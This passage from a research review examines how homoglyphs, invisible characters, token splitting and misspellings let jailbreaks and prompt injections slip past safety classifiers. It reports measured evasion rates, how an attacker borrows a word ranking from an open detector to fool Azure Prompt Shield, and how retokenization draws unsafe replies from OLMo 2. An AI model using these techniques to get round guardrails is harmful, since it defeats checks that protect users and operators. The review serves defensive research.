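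All the results have two other limitations. The researchers tested only attacks, so we can't tell whether a detector that caught an altered attack had recognised it or would have flagged any text with odd characters. They also acknowledge that the changes may have made the attacks less useful, and call for more rigorous measurement. For example, BERT-Attack changed a request for "sensitive information" about a patient into a milder one for "specific information", so a detector that flags the first and passes the second has not necessarily made a mistake.

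### Borrowing a ranking from another detector

Azure Prompt Shield returns only a label, so an attacker has no scores to use for ranking words by importance. Hackett and colleagues instead ranked the words with ProtectAI v2, whose scores anyone can see, and then tested the altered text on Azure. If two detectors depend on similar words, a ranking from one should help an attacker evade the other.

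The paper reports gains as relative increases, which makes the jailbreak gains look larger than they are. With a borrowed ranking, TextFooler's success rate rose from 11.54 to 12.82 percent, which is one more jailbreak out of 78 but is listed as a gain of 11.11 percent. TextBugger had the largest gain, listed as 33.33 percent, with three more jailbreaks. Pruthi, a method that introduces spelling mistakes, succeeded on two fewer.

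The results for prompt injections are more convincing because there were more texts and the gains were larger.

| Method | Injections passed, original ranking | Injections passed, borrowed ranking | Change, of 476 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 61.34% | 71.64% | +49 |
| Alzantot | 61.97% | 72.06% | +48 |
| TextFooler | 63.03% | 72.06% | +43 |
| BAE | 63.03% | 71.01% | +38 |
| BERT-Attack | 65.34% | 73.11% | +37 |
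| DeepWordBug | 63.66% | 67.44% | +18 |
| TextBugger | 69.96% | 70.80% | +4 |
| Pruthi | 62.18% | 61.55% | −3 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. Five methods got 37 to 49 more texts past the detector, a gain of about 8 to 10 percentage points, so hiding a classifier's scores gives less protection than it seems to. However, the test covered only one pair of detectors, and Hackett and colleagues say they do not know why the rankings transfer.

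### Spam filters on real phones

Salman and colleagues confirmed that invisible characters and homoglyphs survive delivery between phones, and also used them to test spam filters. Spam filters do a similar task to language-model guardrails, but the text they screen is intended for a person to read.

The researchers tested three phone apps at their default settings, sending messages from a new SIM card so the sender's reputation would not affect the result. They also tested open models and trained several of their own. For the visible changes, they altered only words from a list of 500 common in spam and left web addresses and phone numbers unchanged. Spelling changes could affect only one character per word.

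The table shows the share of spam that each filter caught. The last four rows cover an open model and three models that the researchers trained.

| Filter | Unaltered | Added space | Similar word | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo (Android app) | 89.6% | 47.3% | 72.5% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield (iPhone app) | 78.5% | 51.4% | 68.6% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS (iPhone app) | 79.3% | 54.8% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
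| Open RoBERTa model | 99.7% | 58.7% | 76.0% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| BERT | 99.0% | 94.1% | 97.2% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| fastText | 96.9% | 76.3% | 70.7% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.8% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

Spam altered with homoglyphs got past each of the three apps more than half the time. If each app still missed all the spam it had missed before the change, homoglyphs caused Mezo to miss 54 percent of the spam it had previously caught, VeroSMS 49 percent and SMS Shield 46 percent. Replacing a word with a similar one was much less effective.

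Models that count words without regard to order, such as the support vector machine, did worst. The support vector machine caught less than a fifth of the altered spam under every type of change, probably because the altered keywords no longer matched its vocabulary. BERT withstood every change except homoglyphs. Its tokenizer probably discards invisible characters, but that doesn't help against homoglyphs.

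The size of some of these drops is uncertain because the baselines conflict. The study describes the altered messages as versions of 300 spam texts drawn at random from a test set of 5,000. The RoBERTa model reportedly caught 99.7 percent of the sample but only 68.23 percent of the full set, a gap too large to be due to chance. Several of the published percentages are also possible with a sample of 392 messages but not with 300. The app results look more reliable because the apps' catch rates on the sample are within six percentage points of those in the main test.

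The study also found that some filters perform poorly even on unaltered messages. Of the three online services it tested, SpamHunter caught 14.56 percent of the spam and OOPSpam caught 31.25 percent. Plino caught 83.42 percent but also flagged 64.96 percent of legitimate messages.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested how many characters an attacker has to change to evade a RoBERTa model that detects AI-written text. The detector caught every unaltered sample. When homoglyphs replaced 5 percent of the characters, about 15 per text, 13 percent of the samples got through. Replacing 10 percent of the characters let 32 percent of the samples through, and replacing 20 percent let 41 percent through. Replacing 30 percent let no more through. At that point the average score was 0.58 and the detector still caught 59 percent of the samples, which suggests that it scored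 most samples close to 1 and the rest close to 0.

### Current guardrails

Many newer guardrails are language models trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared fifteen of them on Russian requests. They altered each request in eight fixed ways, such as writing Russian in Latin letters, inserting symbols, or typing as if the keyboard were set to the wrong language. Unlike Hackett and colleagues, they altered harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The table shows eight of the fifteen, with their sizes in billions of parameters.

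| Guardrail | Size | Harmful missed, unaltered | Harmful missed, altered | Harmless flagged, unaltered | Harmless flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 | 10% | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| PolyGuard Smol | 0.5 | 22% | 41% | 4% | 8% |
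| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

The changes raised the miss rate on harmful requests by 6 to 19 percentage points for twelve of the fifteen guardrails. Small models did worst. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of YuFeng-XGuard missed 31 percent of the altered requests, and the eight-billion-parameter version missed 21 percent. Qwen3Guard's three sizes missed 21, 18 and 15 percent, from smallest to largest.

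The three classifiers that did not get worse were all versions of Meta's Llama Guard. Llama Guard 4 missed 38 percent of the harmful requests before the changes and 16 percent afterward, but it also flagged 24 percent of the altered harmless requests, compared with 7 percent of the unaltered ones. Strange text seems to make it more likely to flag a request, harmful or not. A test that used only harmful requests would therefore have made the changes appear to improve it. The comparison of harmless requests is inexact because the unaltered set was larger, and the extra requests may have been easier to classify.

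HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which the researchers built themselves, had the lowest miss rate on altered requests among the fifteen classifiers. They had trained it on altered text, including five of the eight kinds of change in the test, and had used this test during development. In a separate breakdown, it wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of unaltered harmless requests and 26.2 percent of harmless requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout. People use the wrong layout by accident, so these false alarms would affect real users.

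False alarms are a problem even without odd characters. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a prompt-injection detector that had an F1 above 0.98 on texts like those in its training data but flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security topics from public collections. For the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained, no threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10 percent or less on such prompts. When a detector already flags this many harmless prompts, there is little room to make it more sensitive to altered text.

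The miss rates in the Russian test are far lower than most of Hackett and colleagues' success rates, but that doesn't prove that guardrails have improved that much. The Russian test used eight changes fixed in advance and did not search for the words or characters that mattered most to each guardrail. It also used mainly harmful requests, whose subject remains clear after a change, whereas a prompt injection may differ from a harmless instruction by only a few words. *SelfGrader* (2026) found that Llama Guard became highly unstable when emoji split its input into unfamiliar tokens, although the paper's own detector, which uses a language model's internal scores for possible answers, did not get worse.

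### Reading errors and judgement errors

A classifier can fail on an altered text because it cannot work out what the text says, or because it understands the text but still chooses the wrong label. To try to separate these causes, *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve general-purpose AI models to moderate Chinese text. It instructed each model to write down what it saw, then the writer's likely intended message, and then a label.

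Most Chinese characters consist of smaller parts, which gives an attacker extra ways to alter text. For example, an attacker can replace 加 ("add") with its two parts, 力口, or with two similar-looking Japanese symbols, カロ. Wang and colleagues kept only changes that a person could undo. Two annotators who saw altered characters one at a time, with no context, named the original in 99.13 percent of their answers.

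The benchmark has 980 texts, and the models had to label each one as hostile to a group, abusive in some other way, harmless, or too dependent on context to judge. Each model's judgment of an altered text was compared with its judgment of the original under the same conditions. Across 176,916 such comparisons, the share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points.

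The models kept 75.7 percent of the labels they had got right on the originals, so they lost about a quarter of them, while misses rose by 6.1 points. The low baseline explains much of the difference between these figures, as the published results imply that the models labeled only about half of the originals correctly. Out of every 100 comparisons, about 50 labels were right at first. Twelve of those became wrong, and seven wrong ones became right. Part of the loss probably comes from inconsistent labeling of difficult texts, which people found difficult too. Agreement between two annotators, before they resolved their differences, was only 0.333 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

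The models also varied widely. The next table gives results for one model from each of the six families, on a subset of 157 texts with changes throughout. The last two columns show the share of correct labels that stayed correct after the text was changed.

| Model | Correct on originals | Kept after splitting into parts | Kept after lookalikes from other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.2% | 98.1% | 91.5% |
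| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.4% | 88.2% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0% | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.7% | 85.6% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.6% | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 66.2% | 51.9% | 43.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary text was a poor predictor of robustness. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Intern-S1-Pro were almost equally accurate on the original text, but Gemini kept more than twice as many of its correct labels when the researchers substituted lookalike characters. Small size does not explain Intern-S1-Pro's weaker result, since it has a trillion parameters.

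Lookalike characters misled the models more than splitting did when the models received text, but slightly less when they received a picture of the text. One would expect this if the character codes cause the problem, because a picture contains only the characters' shapes.

The benchmark also suggests that perturbations work both by hiding keywords and by disrupting the input in general. Wang and colleagues marked the words that determined each label, then altered those words, the surrounding text, or both. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points when they altered the key words, 2.1 points when they altered the surrounding text, and 8.5 points when they altered both. The larger effect of altering key words hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the number of altered characters. These were large general models, however, and a small classifier might depend more heavily on a few words.

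The researchers compared each model's transcription with the altered text, then its version of the intended message with the original, and then its label with the correct one. They recorded the first step that failed. On altered texts, 24.8 percent of the answers failed at transcription, 12.0 percent at recovering the message and 32.8 percent at labelling. The other 30.4 percent passed every step.

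Judgement errors were therefore the largest group, but altered characters did not cause all of them, because the models had mislabelled about half of the originals. The models labelled about 45 percent of the altered texts correctly, but only 30.4 percent of their answers passed every step. In roughly 15 percent of cases, then, a model misread the text or misunderstood the message and still gave the right label. When transcriptions had to match more closely, reading errors rose to 33.8 percent and judgement errors fell to 26.5 percent.

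## Why can a language model understand text that its classifier misreads?

A language model can often understand altered text that its classifier misreads, because the two differ in size, training data, task, tokenizer and input length. The classifier is usually much smaller. Developers train language models on vast amounts of web text, full of typing errors, slang and odd formatting. Classifiers learn to flag attacks from far fewer labelled examples, most of them cleanly written.

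A language model learns by predicting the next token. After "I bought a lotery", it can predict "ticket" more easily if it treats "lotery" as "lottery". Training rewards a classifier only for giving the right label, which the classifier can often do on clean text without learning to recognize misspelled words.

The classifier and the language model may also split the same text into different tokens, and they may receive different amounts of text. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) contrasts Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which reads 512 tokens at a time, with GPT-5.1, which can take in 400,000. An operator can screen a long document in pieces, but the classifier then judges each piece without the rest. Broken words take up more tokens, so each piece holds less text.

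### How a language model reassembles broken words

Ordinary text gives language models plenty of practice at joining word fragments. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, receives "northeastern" as four tokens: "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", according to *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024). None of these tokens means "north" or "east", so the model has to combine them to interpret the word.

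Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for this process inside the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They took words that normally form one token, split them at random into two to five pieces, and gave the model the pieces after the text that preceded the word. At each layer, they checked which word's usual vector was closest to the model's vector for the last piece. By the middle layers, it was the original word in more than 80 percent of cases. When the researchers instead swapped, deleted or added a letter, the model recovered the original word in only about 40 percent of cases.

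Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found that the process has two stages. First, attention carries a signal from the earlier fragments to the last one. Then a feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes each position separately, combines that signal with the last fragment. In Llama 2, both stages begin mainly in the second of its 32 layers.

The researchers separated the two stages by comparing words that share a fragment. Llama 2 reassembles "poor" well from po + or, but does badly with "error" from err + or. Copying the attention output from "poor" into "error" closed 53 percent of the gap between failure and success, and the word that emerged was "poor". They also compared fo + lder, which works, with fo + od, which does not. Because both start with the same fragment, copying the attention output made almost no difference, but copying the feed-forward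 network's output closed 53 percent of the gap. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models, although some spread them over more layers.

Whether a language model can recover a split word depends on where the split falls. Llama 2 recovers "advanced" from "ad" + "vanced" but not from "advance" + "d". After "advance" + "d", it predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it takes the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

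In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case, in which a model receives every letter as a separate token. The table shows how well seven models answered easy multiple-choice science questions. The last column is calculated from the drops reported in the paper.

| Model | Parameters | Correct, usual tokens | Correct, single letters |
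|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 89.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 92.3% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 87.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 88.6% | 52.8% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 83.5% | 25.1% |

The best models lost only two or three percentage points of accuracy. To check that these models relied on recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed the part of each model's internal activity that corresponded to those words. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal started in the early layers but hardly changed when it started in the late layers, because by then the model had already used the words to interpret the question.

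### Why a small classifier may do this less well

Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the smaller models recovered words less well in their early layers and lost more accuracy. Most safety classifiers in perturbation research are smaller than any model in the table, which suggests they would do even worse. But size doesn't fully explain the results, since Mistral, with seven billion parameters, did about as badly as random guessing among four options.

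None of these studies looked inside a safety classifier, but there is evidence from BERT, which many classifiers build on. *Adv-BERT* (2020) added one typo to each of a set of film reviews. Accuracy fell from 92.9 to 69.0 percent when the typo was in the word that most influenced the classifier's output, and to 86.1 percent when it was in a random word. BERT evidently failed to recover many of the misspelled words, even with the rest of the sentence intact. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, cites a broader evaluation in which BERT, RoBERTa and two other models of that generation got noticeably worse on every task and with every type of misspelling.

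Training on altered text may help a small classifier make up for its size. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested jailbreak detectors on text with swapped letters, digits in place of letters, and invisible characters. A detector based on Gemma 2, with two billion parameters, fell from an F1 of 0.974 on clean text to 0.687 and missed 44 percent of the altered attacks. A DeBERTa detector fell to 0.684 because it flagged most of the altered texts, including roughly four fifths of the harmless ones. A third detector, with only 130 million parameters, fell only from 0.960 to 0.927. It had been trained on altered text, but it also had a different design and much more training data, so it is unclear from this comparison how much the altered examples contributed.

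A study of translation also suggests that model size matters. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards, models that decide whether an AI agent may take its next action. They translated the user's request into five languages and left everything else, including the action, unchanged. Every significant drop in the share of attacks caught was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest drop was 7.4 percentage points. Typing errors and rewording in English had much less effect.

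The strongest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts in every language, and also when the researchers removed the request altogether. It didn't need the translations to reach those verdicts, so their consistency across languages doesn't show that it understood the translations.

### Understanding without refusal

A language model may read an unusual text correctly and still fail to treat it as harmful. It learns to read from a huge range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower one, so its abilities extend to kinds of text that its safety training does not cover. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt described this problem in 2023 as mismatched generalisation.

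The same thing can happen to a classifier built from a language model, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger's results fit this idea. Four guards specially trained on English examples to judge agents' actions changed about 6.3 percent of their verdicts when the request was in Swahili or Amharic, after subtracting the changes caused by an added space. Five general models of broadly similar size changed 2.5 to 3.0 percent. However, not all the changes were errors, and one of the specially trained guards flagged fewer harmless actions after translation.

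*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) separated reading from refusal by changing only how text is split into tokens. For example, a model might receive "table" as ta + ble. The text stays the same byte for byte, so its meaning does too.

This method would not get past an ordinary filter, because a user who types a message can't control how the software splits it into tokens, and a separate classifier would split the text in its usual way. An attacker would need an open model or a service that accepts token numbers directly. The experiment is relevant here because it isolates the effect of unfamiliar tokens on a language model.

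The main model was OLMo 2, an open model with seven billion parameters. With the usual tokens, it gave no unsafe replies to 200 harmful requests. With heavy random splitting, 22.8 percent of attempts produced an unsafe reply. That rose to 40.0 percent with adversarial splits, which the researchers had selected because they made the model more likely to comply. The true rates are probably lower, because another model, Llama Guard 3, classified the replies and sometimes labeled harmless ones unsafe. A person checked 56 replies that it had labeled unsafe in an earlier run and found that only 39 were harmful.

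Wolf and colleagues then trained two probes on OLMo 2's internal activity at the end of normally split prompts. The refusal probe learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the topic probe learned to sort harmful requests into six subjects, such as fraud or misinformation. The researchers tested both probes, without further training, on 63 other harmful requests. The random splits in the table added as many tokens to each request as the adversarial splits did.

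| Tokens | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random splits | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Adversarial splits | 31.7% | 58.7% |
| Chance or simple guess | 50% | 35% |

The last row gives the baselines, which are random guessing for the refusal probe and always choosing the most common topic for the topic probe. Under adversarial splits, the refusal probe fell below chance, meaning it classified most of the harmful requests as harmless. The topic probe stayed well above its baseline.

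The random splits, which are the important control, made both probes less accurate, so some of the loss comes from broken words in general. The adversarial splits made the refusal probe fail on 18 more of the 63 requests than the random splits did, but the topic probe failed on no more. The researchers also aimed splits at the topic probe. It then failed on 36 of the 49 requests it had previously got right, while the refusal probe still recognised about 90 percent of all 63 as harmful. They ran this test before correcting errors in how they formatted the prompts, so it is weaker evidence.

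Recognising a text's topic is weak evidence of understanding, because a model could detect that a text concerns fraud without grasping what the user wants. The unsafe replies are better evidence that OLMo 2 could read many of the requests, since it could hardly give relevant help otherwise.

Wolf and colleagues tested whether the adversarial splits had disabled OLMo 2's ability to refuse or had only failed to trigger it. They measured the average difference in the model's activity between harmful and harmless prompts, called the refusal direction, and added it while the model answered the 80 requests whose splits had produced unsafe replies. OLMo 2 then refused 78.7 percent of them and gave unsafe replies to 5.0 percent. Adding a random change of the same size produced no refusals and left 92.5 percent of the replies unsafe. The model could therefore still refuse, but the altered tokens had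 not triggered refusal.

In a related control, adding the refusal direction also made the model refuse 55 percent of harmless prompts, so the result doesn't show that the model had internally classified the requests as harmful. The probes and this test cover one model, and other models may differ.

A weaker refusal signal also does not always lead to a harmful reply. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, identified about 50 neurons that strongly affect the wording of refusals. Disabling them changed the form of 80 percent of replies to 520 harmful requests, but only three replies complied, all with disclaimers. Measuring only the internal signal would have overestimated the danger.

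Mismatched generalisation can affect text that anyone could type. When Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each request, the share of OLMo 2's replies that were unsafe rose from zero to 19.5 percent. Extra training on varied splits almost eliminated the effect.

### Does the meaning survive?

Heavier changes can make the language model misread the text too. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (October 2026), Maddula tried to measure understanding separately from safe behaviour. Maddula altered each of 300 harmful requests in six ways, then gave the originals and the altered versions, 2,100 prompts in all, to five open models with three to nine billion parameters.

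Another language model judged most of the 10,500 replies, sorting them by whether they gave harmful help, handled the request safely, showed that the replying model had misunderstood, or were too unclear to classify. The table leaves out the last group, which never exceeded 1.4 percent.

| Version of the request | Harmful help | Safe reply | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
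| Emojis added | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Homoglyphs | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Digits for letters | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Digits, homoglyphs and emojis | 2.4% | 62.4% | 34.5% |
| Encoded in Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

Base64 is a standard encoding that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The models usually failed to decode it, and some responses included a statement that the decoding had worked, followed by an answer to a different question. Mistral 7B responded to one encoded request with a recipe for tomato sauce. It also misread "573p-by-573p", a disguised "step-by-step", as the dimensions of an image.

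Maddula followed up the 343 cases in which a model had given harmful help with the unaltered request. With digits in place of letters, the model misunderstood the request in 242 of these cases and replied safely in only 67. A test that counted only harmful replies would have made this look like a safety improvement. With invisible characters, the model misunderstood the request in one case and still gave harmful help in 240.

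So language models understand text with invisible characters well and text with homoglyphs fairly well, but they often misunderstand encoded text and text with digits in place of letters, at least when the models are small. Results also vary by model. When digits replaced letters, Gemma 2 9B misunderstood 3 percent of the requests and Mistral 7B misunderstood 84 percent. Mistral also did worst with single letters in the study by Yang and colleagues.

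Recovering a missing character also depends on how much context surrounds it. A reader can often restore a missing letter from the rest of the word but can't work out a missing digit from the rest of a sum. The lookalike for 7 in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* therefore does more damage than a lookalike letter would.

Maddula's pooled figures have several limitations. Mistral accounted for 85 percent of all the harmful replies. Several of the changes also turned the request into a question or added emojis, so the figures don't isolate the effect of, for example, invisible characters. The judge probably overcounted misunderstandings, because a human checker confirmed only 19 of 29 on the three heaviest kinds of change. All the models whose compression is documented stored each parameter in about four bits, which may have made them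 worse at understanding text.

The follow-up figures can also be used to check for mismatched generalisation. In 1,157 cases, a model had not given harmful help with the unaltered request. The published counts imply that the model did give harmful help in 18 of those cases when the request contained invisible characters, and in 46 when it contained homoglyphs. Most of the harmful replies to altered text therefore came from models that would have complied anyway, mainly Mistral. By contrast, every misspelled request that got an unsafe reply from OLMo 2 had received a safe reply when unaltered. A light change may only get a request past the classifier, or it may also weaken the language model's own refusal.

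### What a test must measure at both readers

Neither Maddula nor Wolf and colleagues tested a separate classifier on the altered requests, while most studies of classifiers do not check what the language model does with the text. To establish a harmful bypass, a study has to run the same texts through both. Let x be the original text and x′ the altered one. As before, f is 1 if the classifier flags a text. Let g be 1 if the language model, with no classifier in front of it, carries out the original harmful request. A harmful bypass requires

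f(x) = 1, f(x′) = 0 and g(x′) = 1

for the same text. Separate averages are not enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier flags 100 requests and passes 60 of them after a change, and that the language model carries out 30 of the 100 altered requests. If the two results were unrelated, one would expect about 18 harmful bypasses, but the true number could be anything from zero to 30. It could easily be below 18, because the heaviest changes may be both the likeliest to get past the classifier and the likeliest to confuse the language model.

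The study should also measure g(x), the language model's response to the original text. If g(x) is 1, the classifier was the only barrier, and if it is 0, the change has also defeated the language model's safety training. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), for example, the model behind the classifier refused most of the test requests on its own, and attacks succeeded only 3 and 6 percent of the time without a classifier. Even a complete failure of the classifier could therefore have added little harm on that set.

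Tests should also give the classifier and the language model harmless texts with the same changes. Otherwise, a classifier that flags anything odd would look robust. Harmless tasks also show whether the language model can still understand the changed text. Maddula's study included no harmless tasks and counted short refusals as safe replies, so some of those refusals may have come from models that had not understood the request.

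Finally, studies often use another safety classifier to judge whether the reply is harmful. In the study by Wolf and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 classified 73 percent of the models' meaningless replies, such as one word repeated many times, as unsafe. When the researchers stopped counting such replies as successes in part of their analysis, one attack's success rate against a specially trained Gemma model fell from 64.0 to 24.5 percent.

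## Does cleaning the text first solve the problem?

Cleaning a text before the classifier reads it can undo much character injection, but not word substitution. It also damages some legitimate text, especially in languages other than English. Most cleaning is normalisation, which converts different encodings or spellings to one standard form.

The table shows how each step of a typical cleaner changes a harmless, made-up sentence. The sentence starts with one fault for each step to repair, and brackets mark what a reader would not see on screen.

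| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| None | B%75y ｔｈｅ bl(invisible character)ue l(Cyrillic o)ttery (three spaces) tikcet |
| Decode | Buy ｔｈｅ bl(invisible character)ue l(Cyrillic o)ttery (three spaces) tikcet |
| Apply compatibility normalisation | Buy the bl(invisible character)ue l(Cyrillic o)ttery (three spaces) tikcet |
| Remove invisible characters | Buy the blue l(Cyrillic o)ttery (three spaces) tikcet |
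| Map lookalikes | Buy the blue lottery (three spaces) tikcet |
| Repair spacing | Buy the blue lottery tikcet |
| Correct spelling | Buy the blue lottery ticket |

### Decoding and compatibility normalisation

Web addresses can represent the letter u as %75, and a decoder can turn it back only if it is built to look for that encoding. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, describes a scanner that caught lookalike characters, invisible characters and full-width letters but missed instructions in Base64 or in the encoding that web addresses use.

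Decoding once may not be enough, because a later cleaning step can create a new encoded character. Compatibility normalisation, for example, changes a full-width percent sign into an ordinary one, which may complete a code that the decoder has already passed over. The payments study recommends decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing and scanning it after each pass, although it did not test layered encodings. Decoding can also destroy text the writer meant to include, such as "%75" in a lesson about web addresses.

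Unicode contains many variants of ordinary characters, such as full-width letters and a single character for "fi", so that it can represent text from older systems. The usual compatibility normalisation, NFKC, replaces these variants with their ordinary equivalents. It also joins a letter and a combining mark into one accented character where Unicode has one. The conversion loses some information, such as the superscript in "10²", which becomes "102".

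NFKC does not change the Cyrillic "o" because Unicode classes it as a different letter, not a variant of the Latin one. It also does not correct misspellings in ordinary letters, which is how some attacks survived it in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions.

### Invisible characters that matter

A cleaner can delete most invisible characters from English text without harm. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, deletes several of them, including the zero-width joiner and non-joiner. A later step adds an invisible character before certain lines to stop outside text from closing a quoted block of code. A classifier that reads the finished text would therefore still receive invisible characters.

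Other languages need the joiners. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Consortium, 2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "names of" without a zero-width non-joiner and "a letter" with one. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without the same character, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner to look right. Many emoji also need joiners. The emoji for a female programmer is a woman, a joiner and a laptop, so deleting the joiner leaves two separate pictures.

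A more careful cleaner would keep a joiner only where it changes how the text looks. The Unicode Consortium has rules of this kind for usernames, web addresses and other identifiers. They allow a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, but not in the middle of "lottery". But Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, so most of the joiners the rules allow in Tamil make no visible difference.

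Deleting direction controls or backspaces does not recover the text a person would see. In the earlier account-number example, deleting the direction control leaves 4321, although the screen showed 1234. Boucher and colleagues recommend applying the control instead, so that the stored order matches the displayed order. The classifier then receives 1234, but a language model that receives the original text still gets 4321.

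### Mapping lookalikes

The Unicode Consortium's standard comes with a list of characters that people may confuse. Each has a prototype, the character or characters that represent its shape. To compare two texts, software reduces each to a "skeleton":

1. It puts the characters in the order in which a screen would show them.
2. It splits accented letters into plain letters and combining marks.
3. It deletes invisible characters.
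4. It replaces each remaining character with its prototype and splits any accented letters that result.

Two texts are confusable if their skeletons match, as they do for "paypal" in Latin letters and "paypal" with two Cyrillic ones.

The skeleton is good for checking whether a new username imitates an old one, but it is a poor substitute for the text a classifier reads. The list maps the digit 1 to a lowercase l, so "page 11" becomes "page ll". This does no harm in a comparison, because both texts undergo the same change, but a classifier would receive spellings that were rare in its training data.

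A fixed list also cannot correctly replace a character that stands for different letters in different words. The digit 1 stands for i in "w1n" and l in "1ottery". If the list always replaces 1 with l, "w1n" becomes "wln", which the spelling corrector may not change to "win".

The order of the steps can affect the result too. The blogger paultendo points out in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that the lookalike list and NFKC sometimes convert the same character differently. For example, NFKC turns the long s of old books (ſ) into s, while the list turns it into f.

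Mapping every Cyrillic lookalike to a Latin letter would corrupt ordinary Russian text. The word "сор", which means "litter", would become the English word "cop". Mapping only words that mix scripts, such as "lottery" with one Cyrillic letter, avoids this. But an attacker can write some English words entirely in Cyrillic letters, such as "scope", the standard's example, and a check for mixed scripts would miss them.

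A longer list of lookalike characters can cause more false alarms. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested two lists on nine detectors of AI-written text. One had 47 lookalikes, nearly all Cyrillic or Greek. The other was the Unicode list, which has 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin letters, digits and symbols. The Unicode list altered 15 percent of clean documents and made four detectors wrongly flag more human writing. The shorter list altered 3 percent and did not increase false alarms for any detector.

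The two lists did about equally well at restoring detection after a homoglyph attack. With the short list, the detectors caught between 86 and 104 percent as much AI-written text as they had before the attack, and with the long list, between 80 and 105 percent. However, the short list covered almost exactly the characters that the attack used, so it would probably do worse against other lookalikes.

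### Spacing and spelling

Reducing several spaces to one is easy, although it would break a program in a language like Python, where spaces at the start of a line have meaning. It also leaves "air port" as two words. Because each part is a real word, rejoining them takes a spelling corrector that considers the context.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a small neural network in front of a classifier to correct misspelled words. The network predicts each intended word from the surrounding words and from the word's first letter, last letter and inner letters, ignoring the order of the inner letters. Swapping inner letters therefore has no effect, since "tikcet" and "ticket" give the network the same input. "Casual" and "causal" do too, so the network can distinguish them only by context.

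The network had a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When it did not recognise a word, it could leave the word unchanged, replace it with "a", or pass it to a second network with a larger vocabulary. The table shows how each option affected a BERT classifier of film reviews when an attacker chose the most damaging misspellings. It also includes After the Deadline, an ordinary spelling checker.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | One letter changed | Two letters changed |
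|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Second network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

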